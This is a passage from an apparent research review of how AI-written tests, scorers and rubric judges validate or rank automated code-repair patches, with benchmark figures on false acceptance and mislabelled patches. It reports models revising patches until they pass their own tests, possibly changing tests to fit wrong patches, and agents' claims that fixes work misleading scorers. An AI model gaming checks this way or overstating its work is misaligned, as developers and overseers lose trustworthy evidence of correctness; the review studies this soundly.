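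By the earlier estimate, SWE-agent's filter kept only about a dozen wrong patches. Shared misreadings could explain all of them without visibly changing the overlap. The overlap is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 0.35 to 2, so fixing an issue could still double the odds of writing a successful test for it.

### Tests written after faulty code

A more direct experiment starts with programs known to be wrong. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to small Python exercises. For each exercise, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. The same model then wrote tests for the exercise, either in a new session with only the task description or in the session where it had produced the faulty code.

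Tests from the new session detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. The gap appeared for all five models. Showing a model the faulty code in a new session had a similar effect. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't remove the gap.

The two kinds of test executed about the same share of the code. A test triggers a fault when it uses an input on which the faulty and correct programs differ. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults but still detected more. This suggests that the tests written after the code more often expected the wrong result, which fits the rounding example. However, the exercises are much smaller than real issues, and Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that are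 hard to find.

Mündler and colleagues found no such harm when they showed GPT-4 an incorrect patch before it wrote a test. Its success rate rose by about four issues out of 172, though the names of the changed files may have helped. They graded the tests on the reference patch, so the results don't show whether a test would have accepted the incorrect patch the model had just read.

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* reran GPT-5.6-sol's own checks from 643 repair attempts against the old code, the agent's patched code and the developers' reference patch. Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the old code and passed on the agent's, 370 (26.9%) failed on the reference patch. A filter using these checks would count all 370 as successes for the agent's patch. Not all of them show that the agent misread the problem, since a check can also depend on a harmless detail of a correct patch, such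 as the wording of an error message.

### Fifty wrong patches among 229

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) studied patches and tests written by the same model for the 449 issues in TDD-Bench Verified. For each issue, they took one patch from Agentless and one test from e-Otter++, with both systems using first Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then GPT-4o.

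With Claude, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the test, and 58 of them (33.0%) failed the benchmark. The study calls these percentages overfitting rates, and they correspond to precisions of 78% and 67%, respectively.

The false acceptance rate requires the number of wrong patches before filtering. The study mentions that 229 of Claude's patches were correct in total, which happens to equal the number that passed the generated test. That gives this table:

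| | Correct patches | Incorrect patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated test | 179 | 50 |
| Fail the generated test | 50 | 170 |

With a base rate of 51%, recall is then 78%, the false acceptance rate is 23% and the likelihood ratio is 3.4. These three figures are less certain than the precision because the bottom row is a reconstruction and some of the study's other totals don't match one another.

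We can't attribute all 50 mistakes to shared errors, because the study has no comparison in which a different model wrote the tests. In the earlier experiment with e-Otter++, tests written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted between 34% and 57% of the wrong patches from other, stronger systems, compared with 23% here. But that experiment probably used a more lenient rule, and the stronger systems' mistakes may have been harder to catch. e-Otter++ also chooses its test partly by running candidates on Agentless patches, so some of the agreement in the newer study may come from that selection.

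### Revising a patch until it passes

Many repair systems respond to a failed test by improving the patch instead of discarding it. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on the 220 Claude patches that had failed. In each round, the model read the test, the changed functions and the logs from the old and new code. It then decided whether the patch or the test was at fault and rewrote that one. The loop stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, or after 15 rounds.

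If a rewrite didn't reach that point, the loop kept it only if it scored higher than the previous version. The score gave equal weight to whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and how many changed lines it executed. The score did not measure whether the test's expected result was right.

The loop produced 22 newly passing patches, of which 14 were wrong. One of the 8 correct ones had already been correct before the revision, and the loop broke two patches that had been correct, so the net gain was 5 correct patches. The number of passing patches rose from 229 to 251, and the share of them that were wrong rose from 21.8% to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 newly passing patches were wrong, and the share of wrong patches among all that passed rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

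One case concerns Django's admin pages, which displayed a read-only JSON value in Python's notation, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, instead of JSON's, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The first patch failed a generated test that checked just this example. In outline, the revised patch was:

```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

The revised patch passes the generated test. The hidden test also includes a dictionary whose key is a pair of strings, which JSON can't represent, and it passes only if Django falls back to Python's notation. The revised patch displays the placeholder for an empty value instead, so a field that contains data would look empty to an administrator. The generated test had no such input, so the patch passed and the loop stopped.

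A pass is evidence of correctness to the extent that a wrong patch would have failed. A wrong patch that fails at first can pass after the model edits it to meet the test, so the false acceptance rate rises and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. If this editing loop always continued until the patch passed, a pass would provide no evidence. The patches that enter the loop are also worse than average. In the reconstructed table, 23% of the 220 were correct, compared with 51% of all patches.

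The model changed only the code in most of the successful revisions, which accounted for 18 of the 22 newly passing Claude patches. It changed only the test in 3 and both in 1. A model that is allowed to change both can also make them agree by changing the test to fit a wrong patch. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which the model may revise the code, the tests or both after a failure.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding information from the model:

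| What Claude could see | Newly passing patches | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test and extra diagnostic information | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Extra diagnostic information, but not the test | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Only whether the patch had passed | 14 | 6 | 8 |

Showing the model only the test result removed six wrong patches and two correct ones. With GPT-4o, it removed two wrong patches and four correct ones, so the approach has no clear benefit. It also doesn't make the test independent, because the model can keep changing its patch until a version passes and is kept.

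Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish tests that influence a repair from tests held back for the final judgment. A test is held back only if neither it nor its result can reach the repair system until the system has chosen a patch. One practical way to do this would be to revise a patch with one test and judge it once with another. Wu and colleagues warn that this "may preserve an interpretive dependency" if the same model writes the second test. The second test would probably catch a patch tailored to the first test's example, but both tests might still have 1331 as the expected result.

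A patch can pass a valid test for the issue and still break existing behavior. When Ahmed and colleagues let the loop use the benchmark's tests for the issue, 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them (5.8%) failed regression tests, as did 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%).

### Do agents' own tests improve their patches?

Agents often write tests while they work, whether or not a filter uses them later. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these tests help by changing the instructions given to four models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Two models were asked to write new test files, and the other two were told not to.

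| Model | Changed instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in solved issues is statistically significant. With its original instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 2.4% of issues. After the instructions changed, it wrote them for nearly all issues, solved 27 it had previously failed, and failed 27 it had previously solved. Writing tests may still have a small benefit, since the confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points without tests. The models could also run the project's existing tests under either instruction.

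Most of these test files were quite unlike the tests in a filter. Across five models, they contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. For issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. A printed value can help a model find a bug, but the model has to judge whether the value is right, and it may misread the issue again.

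Better checks don't necessarily lead to better patches either. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, 46% of the passing checks would also have passed on the old code, so they gave no information about the bug. The researchers then had a program rerun each passing check on the old code and report the result to the agent. The share of attempts that ended with only uninformative passes fell from 23.8% to 13.6%, but the share of issues solved rose only from 65.9% to 66.8%. Rerunning a check on the old code doesn't show whether the result it expects is correct.

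Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, studied five older agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that they frequently failed to reproduce the reported issue with a test. Cheng and colleagues report that code owners at Google strongly prefer fixes that come with a reproduction test, because it makes them more confident in the fix. That confidence is misplaced if the patch and the test are based on the same misreading of the issue.

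### Choosing the largest agreement

CodeT uses many samples to reduce the effect of any single mistake. For each HumanEval problem, the model wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests. CodeT then scored each group of matching programs by multiplying its size by the number of tests it passed.

In one problem, a program must check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. An early Codex model wrote 61 correct programs that passed the same 218 tests, and another 30 that passed 226 tests but wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. Counting passed tests alone would have picked the incorrect group, because some of the tests contained the same mistake. Multiplying the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they passed favored the correct group, with a score of 13,298 against 6,780.

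This works only if the right reading is the most common one. In another problem, the program must return a sorted copy of an array, in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd and in descending order if it is even. Four programs added up the whole array instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three programs correctly added only the two values and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474, so CodeT ranked the incorrect programs first. For 53 of the 164 problems, Chen and colleagues found that the same Codex model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked another group first. They attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem.

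CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. *Coding Triangle* (2025) casts doubt on this when the programs come from the same model. It compared which test cases different solutions passed and found that solutions from the same model were especially similar, while people made a wider variety of errors. If 60 of 100 sampled versions of `parse_size` wrongly round down, drawing more samples makes CodeT more likely to choose that group.

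The same agreement can also remove bad tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that generates many programs and tests, compares them as CodeT does, and discards the tests that appear invalid. The system has the same weakness as CodeT when most of the programs share an error.

### A different model for the test

Having a different model write the tests is one way to make shared errors less likely. Chen and colleagues judged weaker models' programs with tests from code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model they used. For all four weaker models, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt was 1.8 to 11 percentage points higher than when CodeT used each model's own tests. But code-davinci-002 also wrote more accurate tests than the others, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model.

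Two different models can still make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and that the correlation is stronger between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A model from another developer is therefore a better choice for writing the tests, though the benefit may shrink as models improve. If that model writes much worse tests, the drop in quality could easily outweigh the benefit of using a more independent model.

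The two jobs can also be trained separately. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains one agent to write tests and another to repair code using the test results. The tests still aren't independent evidence about the final patch, because the repair agent has already used them. The results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that someone with only one model could take the simpler step of having it write the test from the issue in a new session, before it has seen any patch.

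### Cross-checking several pairs

TestHelix, which Li and colleagues presented together with the TestPrism benchmark, has several agents write both a test and a repair for the same issue. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent works alone with a different strategy until its test fails on the old code and passes on its own repair.
2. TestHelix runs each test on the other agents' repairs. A failure may mean that the test is too strict or that the repair is incomplete.
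3. A separate reviewer compares the assertions with the stated requirements, without seeing any of the repairs. The agents then correct their work.
4. If different repairs pass all the approved tests, TestHelix looks for inputs on which they behave differently. It then merges the compatible tests into one suite.

In the rounding example, one agent's test might assert 1331 and another's 1332. Each test would pass on its own agent's patch and fail on the other's. The reviewer would see the disagreement and could look in the issue for the correct value.

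Li and colleagues also had a model improve the agents' instructions over several rounds, using 600 training tasks. The table gives the share of TestPrism tasks on which the tests judged all ten implementations correctly:

| Method | GPT-5.6-sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 23.33% | 24.67% |
| One pair | 20.33% | 21.67% |
| Three pairs, one test suite chosen at random | 21.00% | 22.67% |
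| Three pairs, cross-checked | 27.67% | 29.00% |
| Five pairs, cross-checked | 28.33% | 29.67% |
| Three pairs, cross-checked, with improved instructions | 32.33% | 33.33% |

The full system gained 9.00 percentage points over the ordinary agent with GPT-5.6-sol and 8.67 with Kimi K3. Writing three pairs instead of one added at most one point, while cross-checking them added more than six. All versions of TestHelix had the same limit on model use per task, so the gain from cross-checking doesn't come from a higher limit.

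In each experiment, all the agents use the same model. If they all overlook the sentence about rounding up, their tests and repairs agree and the cross-check finds nothing. The reviewer might still catch the mistake, because it compares the assertions with the issue itself. Even so, the final tests gave the wrong result for at least one implementation on about two thirds of the tasks.

The gain is also less clear for a filter that judges one patch at a time. With GPT-5.6-sol, the full system's tests accepted 69% of the other correct solutions, up from 61% for the ordinary agent, and rejected 87% of incorrect ones, up from 86%. That raises the likelihood ratio from about 4.4 to 5.4. With Kimi K3, acceptance stayed at 64% and rejection fell from 83% to 79%, lowering the ratio from about 3.7 to 3.0. Kimi K3 produced more error-free test suites with TestHelix, but on average its tests let more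 wrong solutions through.

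## Should a failed test reject a patch, lower its rank or send it to a person?

A filter rejects any patch that fails a test. A system can also use test results to rank several patches for the same issue and submit the best one, or to withhold all of them from developers.

If the model's only test contains the `self.parse` mistake, it fails on all four `parse_size` patches, including A and D, which are correct. A filter would then discard all four, whereas a ranking would leave them tied and another rule, such as a vote, would pick one, which may well be correct.

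If a patch's score is the number of tests it passes, then for a correct patch *c* and a wrong patch *w*

score(*c*) − score(*w*) = (tests that only *c* passes) − (tests that only *w* passes)

A test that rejects both patches in a comparison, or accepts both, does not affect which one ranks higher. Tests that reject every patch therefore don't change a ranking, although they are the tests that reduce a filter's recall the most.

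A ranking can still put a wrong patch first if that patch passes a bad test. For example, if the test wrongly expects 1500, a patch that redefines the kilobyte as 1,000 bytes is the only one to pass, so it ranks above two correct patches.

Ranking produces a top patch even when every candidate is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence for a patch chosen from many than for one proposed on its own, because the system had more chances to find a patch that passes. Suppose each wrong patch has an 11% chance of passing, as in Google's 2026 filter. Among 20 wrong patches for the same issue, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or 90%, if their results are independent. Wrong patches for one issue often share a mistake, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of patches.

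### How often is a rejected patch correct?

Whether to discard a patch that fails a test depends on how likely the patch is to be correct anyway. By the odds formula for discarded patches, about 13% of the patches that Google's 2026 filter rejected were correct, compared with 52% of those that Otter++ rejected from the third-ranked repair system it filtered.

The difference comes mostly from the base rate, the share of patches that are correct before filtering. With the Claude Opus 5 tests that Lu and colleagues measured, up to about 17% of rejected patches are correct when the base rate is 34%, and up to about 52% when it is 74%.

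It is thus reasonable to discard a weak agent's patch when it fails a test. A strong agent's patch that fails a test may still be about as likely to be correct as incorrect. In that case, it makes more sense to try another patch for the same issue, or to have someone read the failed assertion and check whether the issue calls for it.

### Ranking patches with generated tests

*Agentless* (2024) shows how much a ranking can gain from poor tests. For each issue, the Agentless system has GPT-4o write 40 patches and 40 draft tests. Each test prints a message saying that it reproduced the issue, that the issue is resolved, or that something else went wrong. Agentless keeps the tests that reproduce the issue on the old code and picks the most common one, ignoring differences in comments, spacing and test names. It then selects a patch in three steps:

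1. It runs the project's existing tests, leaving out those that a model thinks the fix might change, and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
2. It runs the generated test and keeps the patches that resolve the issue. If no patch does, it ignores the test.
3. It submits the patch that occurs most often, again ignoring superficial differences.

Voting alone solved 77 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (25.7%). Adding the existing tests raised this to 81 (27.0%), and adding the generated test raised it to 96 (32.0%), for about $0.25 more per issue.

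Agentless found a test that looked usable for 213 of the 300 issues, but the reference patch passed only 94 of those tests. A filter would therefore have had no valid test for the other 206 issues. A test that no patch can pass does no harm, because of the fallback in step 2.

For 174 issues, none of the 40 patches was correct, so no selection method could have helped. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says more generally that test-based ranking finds the most promising candidate but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. It also warns that voting favours whatever answer the model is biased towards.

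Agentless uses one test per issue. In their 2025 work at Google, Cheng and colleagues used all the tests from 20 runs of their test-writing agent. Let *T* be the generated tests that fail on the old code *R*. The *Ensemble Pass Rate* of a patch *p* is the share of them that pass once the patch is in:

EPR(*p*) = (number of tests *t* in *T* with exec(*t*, *R*∘*p*) = P) / (number of tests in *T*)

Google's repair agent, Passerine, produced 20 candidate fixes per bug without seeing the tests. In 70% of cases, the fix ranked first by this rate was plausible, meaning that it passed the developers' own test for the bug.

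| Fixes selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked fix | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Top three | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Top five | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Every fix with a rate of at least 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The low recall in the first row matters little because it is measured per fix rather than per bug, and a bug with several plausible fixes needs only one of them.

In the last row, the ranking is used as a filter again, with a cut-off of 0.1, and it works very well. With at most 20 tests per bug, a fix needs to pass only one or two of them. Accepting every fix gives a precision of about 0.3, so the precision at this cut-off implies a likelihood ratio of about 20. A low cut-off makes sense when most tests are invalid, because even a correct fix will fail those.

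These figures probably don't apply to all bugs. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran Passerine without generated tests on 23 of their 80 bugs, and it found a plausible fix for only 13 (57%). A ranking can't put a plausible fix first if there isn't one, so the 70% almost certainly refers to a group of bugs that Passerine could usually fix. On a later set of 174 Google bugs, only 27% had any successful fix among 20 attempts. If the ranking put a successful fix first for 70% of those fixable bugs, its top choice would be right for about 19% of the 174.

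More recent systems start from much better patches. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) presents a system that runs a repair agent eight times per issue, has each run write a patch and tests, and applies each run's tests to the other runs' patches. The system solved 376 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 14 more than a rule that ordered the patches by size and took the first. At least one run had written a correct patch for each of 408 issues, so the ranking missed a correct patch for 32. No run solved any of the other 92.

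### Why counting passes stops helping

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined why test-based rankings level off in *R2E-Gym*. They trained one 32-billion-parameter model to repair code and another to write test scripts of about ten varied tests each. The repair model made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of issues with a single attempt, and for 64.4% of issues at least one of the 26 attempts was correct.

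The ranking ordered the patches that did best on the existing tests by how many generated tests each one passed. Choosing the top patch solved 43.7% of issues, and further attempts hardly raised that figure.

The main reason was that few tests distinguished between the patches. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so with ten tests, fewer than two would typically decide the ranking. Many tests passed on the old code, and many others failed on the reference patch because the tests themselves had bugs. Under the formula above, neither kind affects the order.

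Jain and colleagues found that some tests pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones, and they call these tests *toxic*. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues. If only one test in ten favors correct patches, one toxic test is enough to cancel its effect. AI-written tests have improved since that study.

Jain and colleagues also trained a scorer that doesn't run any tests. It reads the issue, the record of the agent's run and the final patch, and answers yes or no to whether the patch is correct. Its score is

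P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where each P is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Choosing by this score solved 42.8% of issues, about the same as the tests.

The scorer relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version given only the patch, its result fell to 37.6%. In one SymPy issue, the scorer accepted a wrong patch, and its attention weights were highest on the agent's remarks that the fix worked and covered edge cases.

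The two methods work better together because they fail for different reasons. The combined method shortlists the patches with the highest scores, then ranks them by the number of tests they pass plus their score. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it only affects the order of patches that pass the same number of tests. This method solved 51.0% of issues. Without the shortlist it solved 49.8%, perhaps because toxic tests could then promote more bad patches. With existing tests but no generated ones it solved 47.4%, so the generated tests contributed 3.6 points.

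### Scorers that run no tests

Later in 2025, scorers overtook test-based rankings. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained one on runs from several models and let it choose among 32 runs per issue in SWE-bench Verified:

| Way of choosing | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Tests, as in Agentless | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Tests, as in DeepSWE, a successor to R2E-Gym | 54.6% | 67.6% |
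| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

For the stronger model, ranking patches with the kind of test Agentless uses did slightly worse than taking a single attempt. A test that helps sort GPT-4o's patches may be useless or slightly harmful when nearly all the patches handle the reported example.

A scorer that ranks well may still make a poor filter. Ranking only requires it to order patches for the same issue correctly, whereas a filter applies one cut-off to all issues, so a score of 0.9 has to mean roughly the same thing for each issue. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a scorer that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One was about three times better *calibrated*, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual share of correct runs. The other often gave correct runs low scores and incorrect runs high ones.

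Even the final version makes many mistakes across issues. Given one correct and one incorrect run picked at random, it scored the correct one higher about 77% of the time for both Qwen models. It also reads the agent's commentary, which misled the R2E-Gym scorer. *Dockerless* (2026) points out that such scorers also don't inspect the rest of the project when they judge a patch.

A checklist can bring in some of that context. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the project and write about 20 requirements for a good fix, each with a weight *w* from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every requirement as met (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = 0). The patch's score is

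*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

For `parse_size`, the requirement "accepts fractions for every unit" would count against patch C, which passed the generated test. But the requirement "changes only the return line" would count against patch D, even though D is correct.

Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The patches chosen using the checklists solved 54.2% of issues, compared with 49.0% for those chosen using tests written by the same Claude model and 50.2% for those chosen by having GPT-5 judge each patch directly. Writing the checklist and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for the tests.

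Some checklist requirements, like the test that rejected patch D, insist on one particular way to fix the bug. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the requirements failed by patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. It classed 46% of these requirements as unhelpful, for this reason among others. The other 54% raised plausible concerns, such as a patch that hid a crash without fixing its cause. This check isn't very independent, since GPT-5 had also graded the patches. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's checklists, so a strict cut-off would reject some of those too.

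To compare ranking methods across experiments, we can calculate how much of the possible improvement each one achieved, from picking a patch at random to always picking a correct one when there is one:

| Method | One attempt | Chosen patch | Best possible choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, tests | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| R2E-Gym, scorer | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
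| R2E-Gym, both | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, tests | 39.6% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 36% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, checklist | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |

Generated tests alone achieved about a third of the possible gain in both experiments. Better agents also leave less room for improvement. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches from three newer models, which solved 76.1% of issues on average. Gemini's choices solved 78.2%, and perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. The gap between average and perfect is narrower partly because there were only three patches to choose from.

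### Deciding to show nothing

None of these rankings has an option to leave the code unchanged. Coding agents don't reliably leave correct code alone either. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on issues for which the code was already correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. When told to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet 4.6 did about the same (65.5%) and GPT-5.4 mini did worse (47.5%). The agents did better when told that making no change could be a successful outcome.

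*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) moved the decision from Google's repair agent to two separate checks. The checks rely on existing tests and a model's judgment and don't generate tests, so they are an alternative to the generated-test filter.

The first check, *abstention*, comes before any repair. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug report, but no code, and predicts the repair agent's "success" or "failure". The system attempts a repair only if the model gives "success" a probability of at least 0.5. The prompt includes five guidelines that the researchers drew from 50 other bugs, such as checking whether the report describes the problem clearly and points to the right place in the code.

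The second check, *validation*, examines each finished patch:

1. It builds the code and runs the existing tests that depend directly on the changed files.
2. It rejects the patch if the last test command the agent ran had failed.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original versions of the changed files, and writes a description of what a correct fix should do.
4. In a second call, the model compares the patch and its test results with that description, and decides whether the patch fixes the bug.

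If the answer is no, the patch gets a confidence score of zero. If it is yes, the score is the exponential of the average log probability of the words in the model's response. The system can show every patch that gets a yes, or only those in the top quarter or top tenth by confidence.

Cambronero and colleagues tested this on 174 bugs reported by people at Google, with 20 repair attempts per bug. A patch counted as successful if it passed the developers' hidden test. The success rates below are averages over the bugs with at least one patch left to show, and each bug counts equally however many patches it has.

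| Check on patches | Success rate without abstention | Success rate with abstention | Bugs left with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.21 | 39 |
| Build and existing tests only | 0.14 | not reported | not reported |
| Model says yes | 0.16 | 0.29 | 33 |
| Top quarter by confidence | 0.21 | 0.35 | 25 |
| Top tenth by confidence | 0.29 | 0.53 | 12 |

Validation alone raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.29, and the build and the existing tests accounted for three percentage points of that increase. With the strictest combination, a developer could expect about one patch in two to be right, but would see patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs.

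The agent could fix many of the missing bugs. For 47 bugs, at least one of its 20 attempts had succeeded. The published rates imply that abstention kept only 17 of these, along with 21 that the agent never fixed. The strictest combination kept 12 bugs, with an average success rate of 0.53. At least 7 of the 12 must have been fixable to produce that average, so the combination lost between 35 and 40 of the 47 fixable bugs.

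Validation also discards many good patches for the bugs that remain. Without abstention, correct patches passed 54% of the time, averaged over bugs, when a positive verdict from the model was enough. This fell to 36% with the top-quarter cut-off and 16% with the top-tenth cut-off. Making several attempts at the same bug partly offsets the loss, as it does with test-based filters.

Abstention still helps even when validation uses the same bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch can lead the model to judge that the bug is fixed, whereas abstention depends more on the quality of the report. The reports accepted at the abstention step were longer, averaging 1,239 characters compared with 772, and mentioned more names from the code.

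The description in step 3 seems to protect against this persuasion. In a variant without it, the model read the whole record of the agent's run and approved 93% of the wrong patches that had passed the existing tests, compared with 42% when it had the description.

The model's description can be wrong, though. One bug report asked for a different number format in a particular case, but the agent changed a setting that affected every case. The description had missed this distinction, and the system accepted the patch even with the top-tenth cut-off. The same kind of shared misreading can let a wrong patch pass a generated test.

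Neither the judge nor a generated test is clearly better, and a system could use both. When asked for a yes-or-no answer on patches that had passed the existing tests, the judge accepted 76% of the correct ones and 42% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Google's 2026 filter, which used the tests its repair agent wrote, had a ratio of 3.6 but kept only 41% of correct patches. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on different sets of bugs. A stricter cut-off raised the judge's precision to as much as three times the starting share of correct patches, or roughly 57%, but greatly lowered its recall.

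### Bugs that come with better evidence

Cambronero and colleagues also tried validation on machine-reported bugs. They assumed that these bugs were worth trying to repair and skipped abstention. The first group was 198 null-pointer errors in Java, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Each report included a record of where the program had crashed. Success meant that the code's owner judged the patch correct, or that one of the researchers did if no owner had reviewed it.

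After the build and existing tests, the success rate was 0.38. The model's yes-or-no answer added little, but the top-quarter cut-off raised the rate to 0.46 and the top-tenth cut-off to 0.62. The top-tenth cut-off multiplied the odds of success by 2.7, about the same as the 2.5 for human-reported bugs. The starting rate was much higher than for those bugs, so 0.62 doesn't mean that the judge worked better here.

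The second group was 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as memory errors while a program runs. These bug reports come with a working reproduction test, so the test is known to be valid. On average, only half of the patches that passed it were acceptable when the researchers compared them with the developers' fix. A patch for a *data race*, where two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination, can pass by adding a lock and still be unacceptable because the lock blocks too much other code.

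Validation with the top-tenth cut-off raised the success rate for a single patch from 0.50 to 0.62. The variant without the written description did slightly better this time, at 0.65. But a developer who looked at four patches that had passed the reproduction test had a 0.74 chance of finding at least one acceptable patch, higher than with any of the validation methods.

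## How far can the labels behind these numbers be trusted?

Most of the precision and recall figures above measure how often generated tests agree with a benchmark's hidden tests. Hidden tests can also accept a wrong patch, such as C, or reject a correct one, such as D. Researchers have audited them for both errors.

### Wrong patches labelled correct

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three repair systems, and this exposed 68 wrong ones (7.8%), each of which failed a test that the reference patch passed.

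A project's full set of tests can still miss a mistake, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which searches for differences in behavior between a patch and the reference patch. It gives GPT-4o-mini both patches and a function they affect, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It then runs each test 20 times on each patch to remove flaky ones. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 45 of the 68 that had failed the wider tests.

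A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the issue may allow both behaviours. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, which gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. Half of the 22 wrong patches, including this one, fixed the reported problem but broke something else.

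An undecided case came from the plotting library Matplotlib, where saving a figure to a file failed because Python couldn't save the figure's canvas. The agent's patch left the canvas empty when the user reloaded the figure, while the reference patch kept it accessible. The issue doesn't specify which behavior is right.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the 877 patches are wrong. They assume that the share of wrong patches among the 77 holds for all 260, and add the 23 that failed the wider tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff. They count every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give 31%.

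Some label errors come from misread test results rather than missing tests. SWE-bench uses a program to extract the results from the text that a test run prints. In one Django task, a test's name and result were on separate lines, and the program recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in the recorded test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After the program and the lists were corrected, 79 patches that had previously passed failed.

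UTBoost also adds tests written by GPT-4o, which exposed 92 wrong patches on 26 of the Verified tasks. One task was to make the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve. The hidden test used data with gaps in both *x* and *y*, so a patch that raised an error when only *x* had gaps still passed. Allowing for overlap, Yu and colleagues found 169 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, which share some tasks.

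*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author as UTBoost, collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Its new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), while UTBoost's extra tests rejected 105.

SWE-ABS gives GPT-5 the issue and the reference patch and has it write tests for the code the patch affects. GPT-5 then writes subtly wrong versions of the patch. If one passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it.

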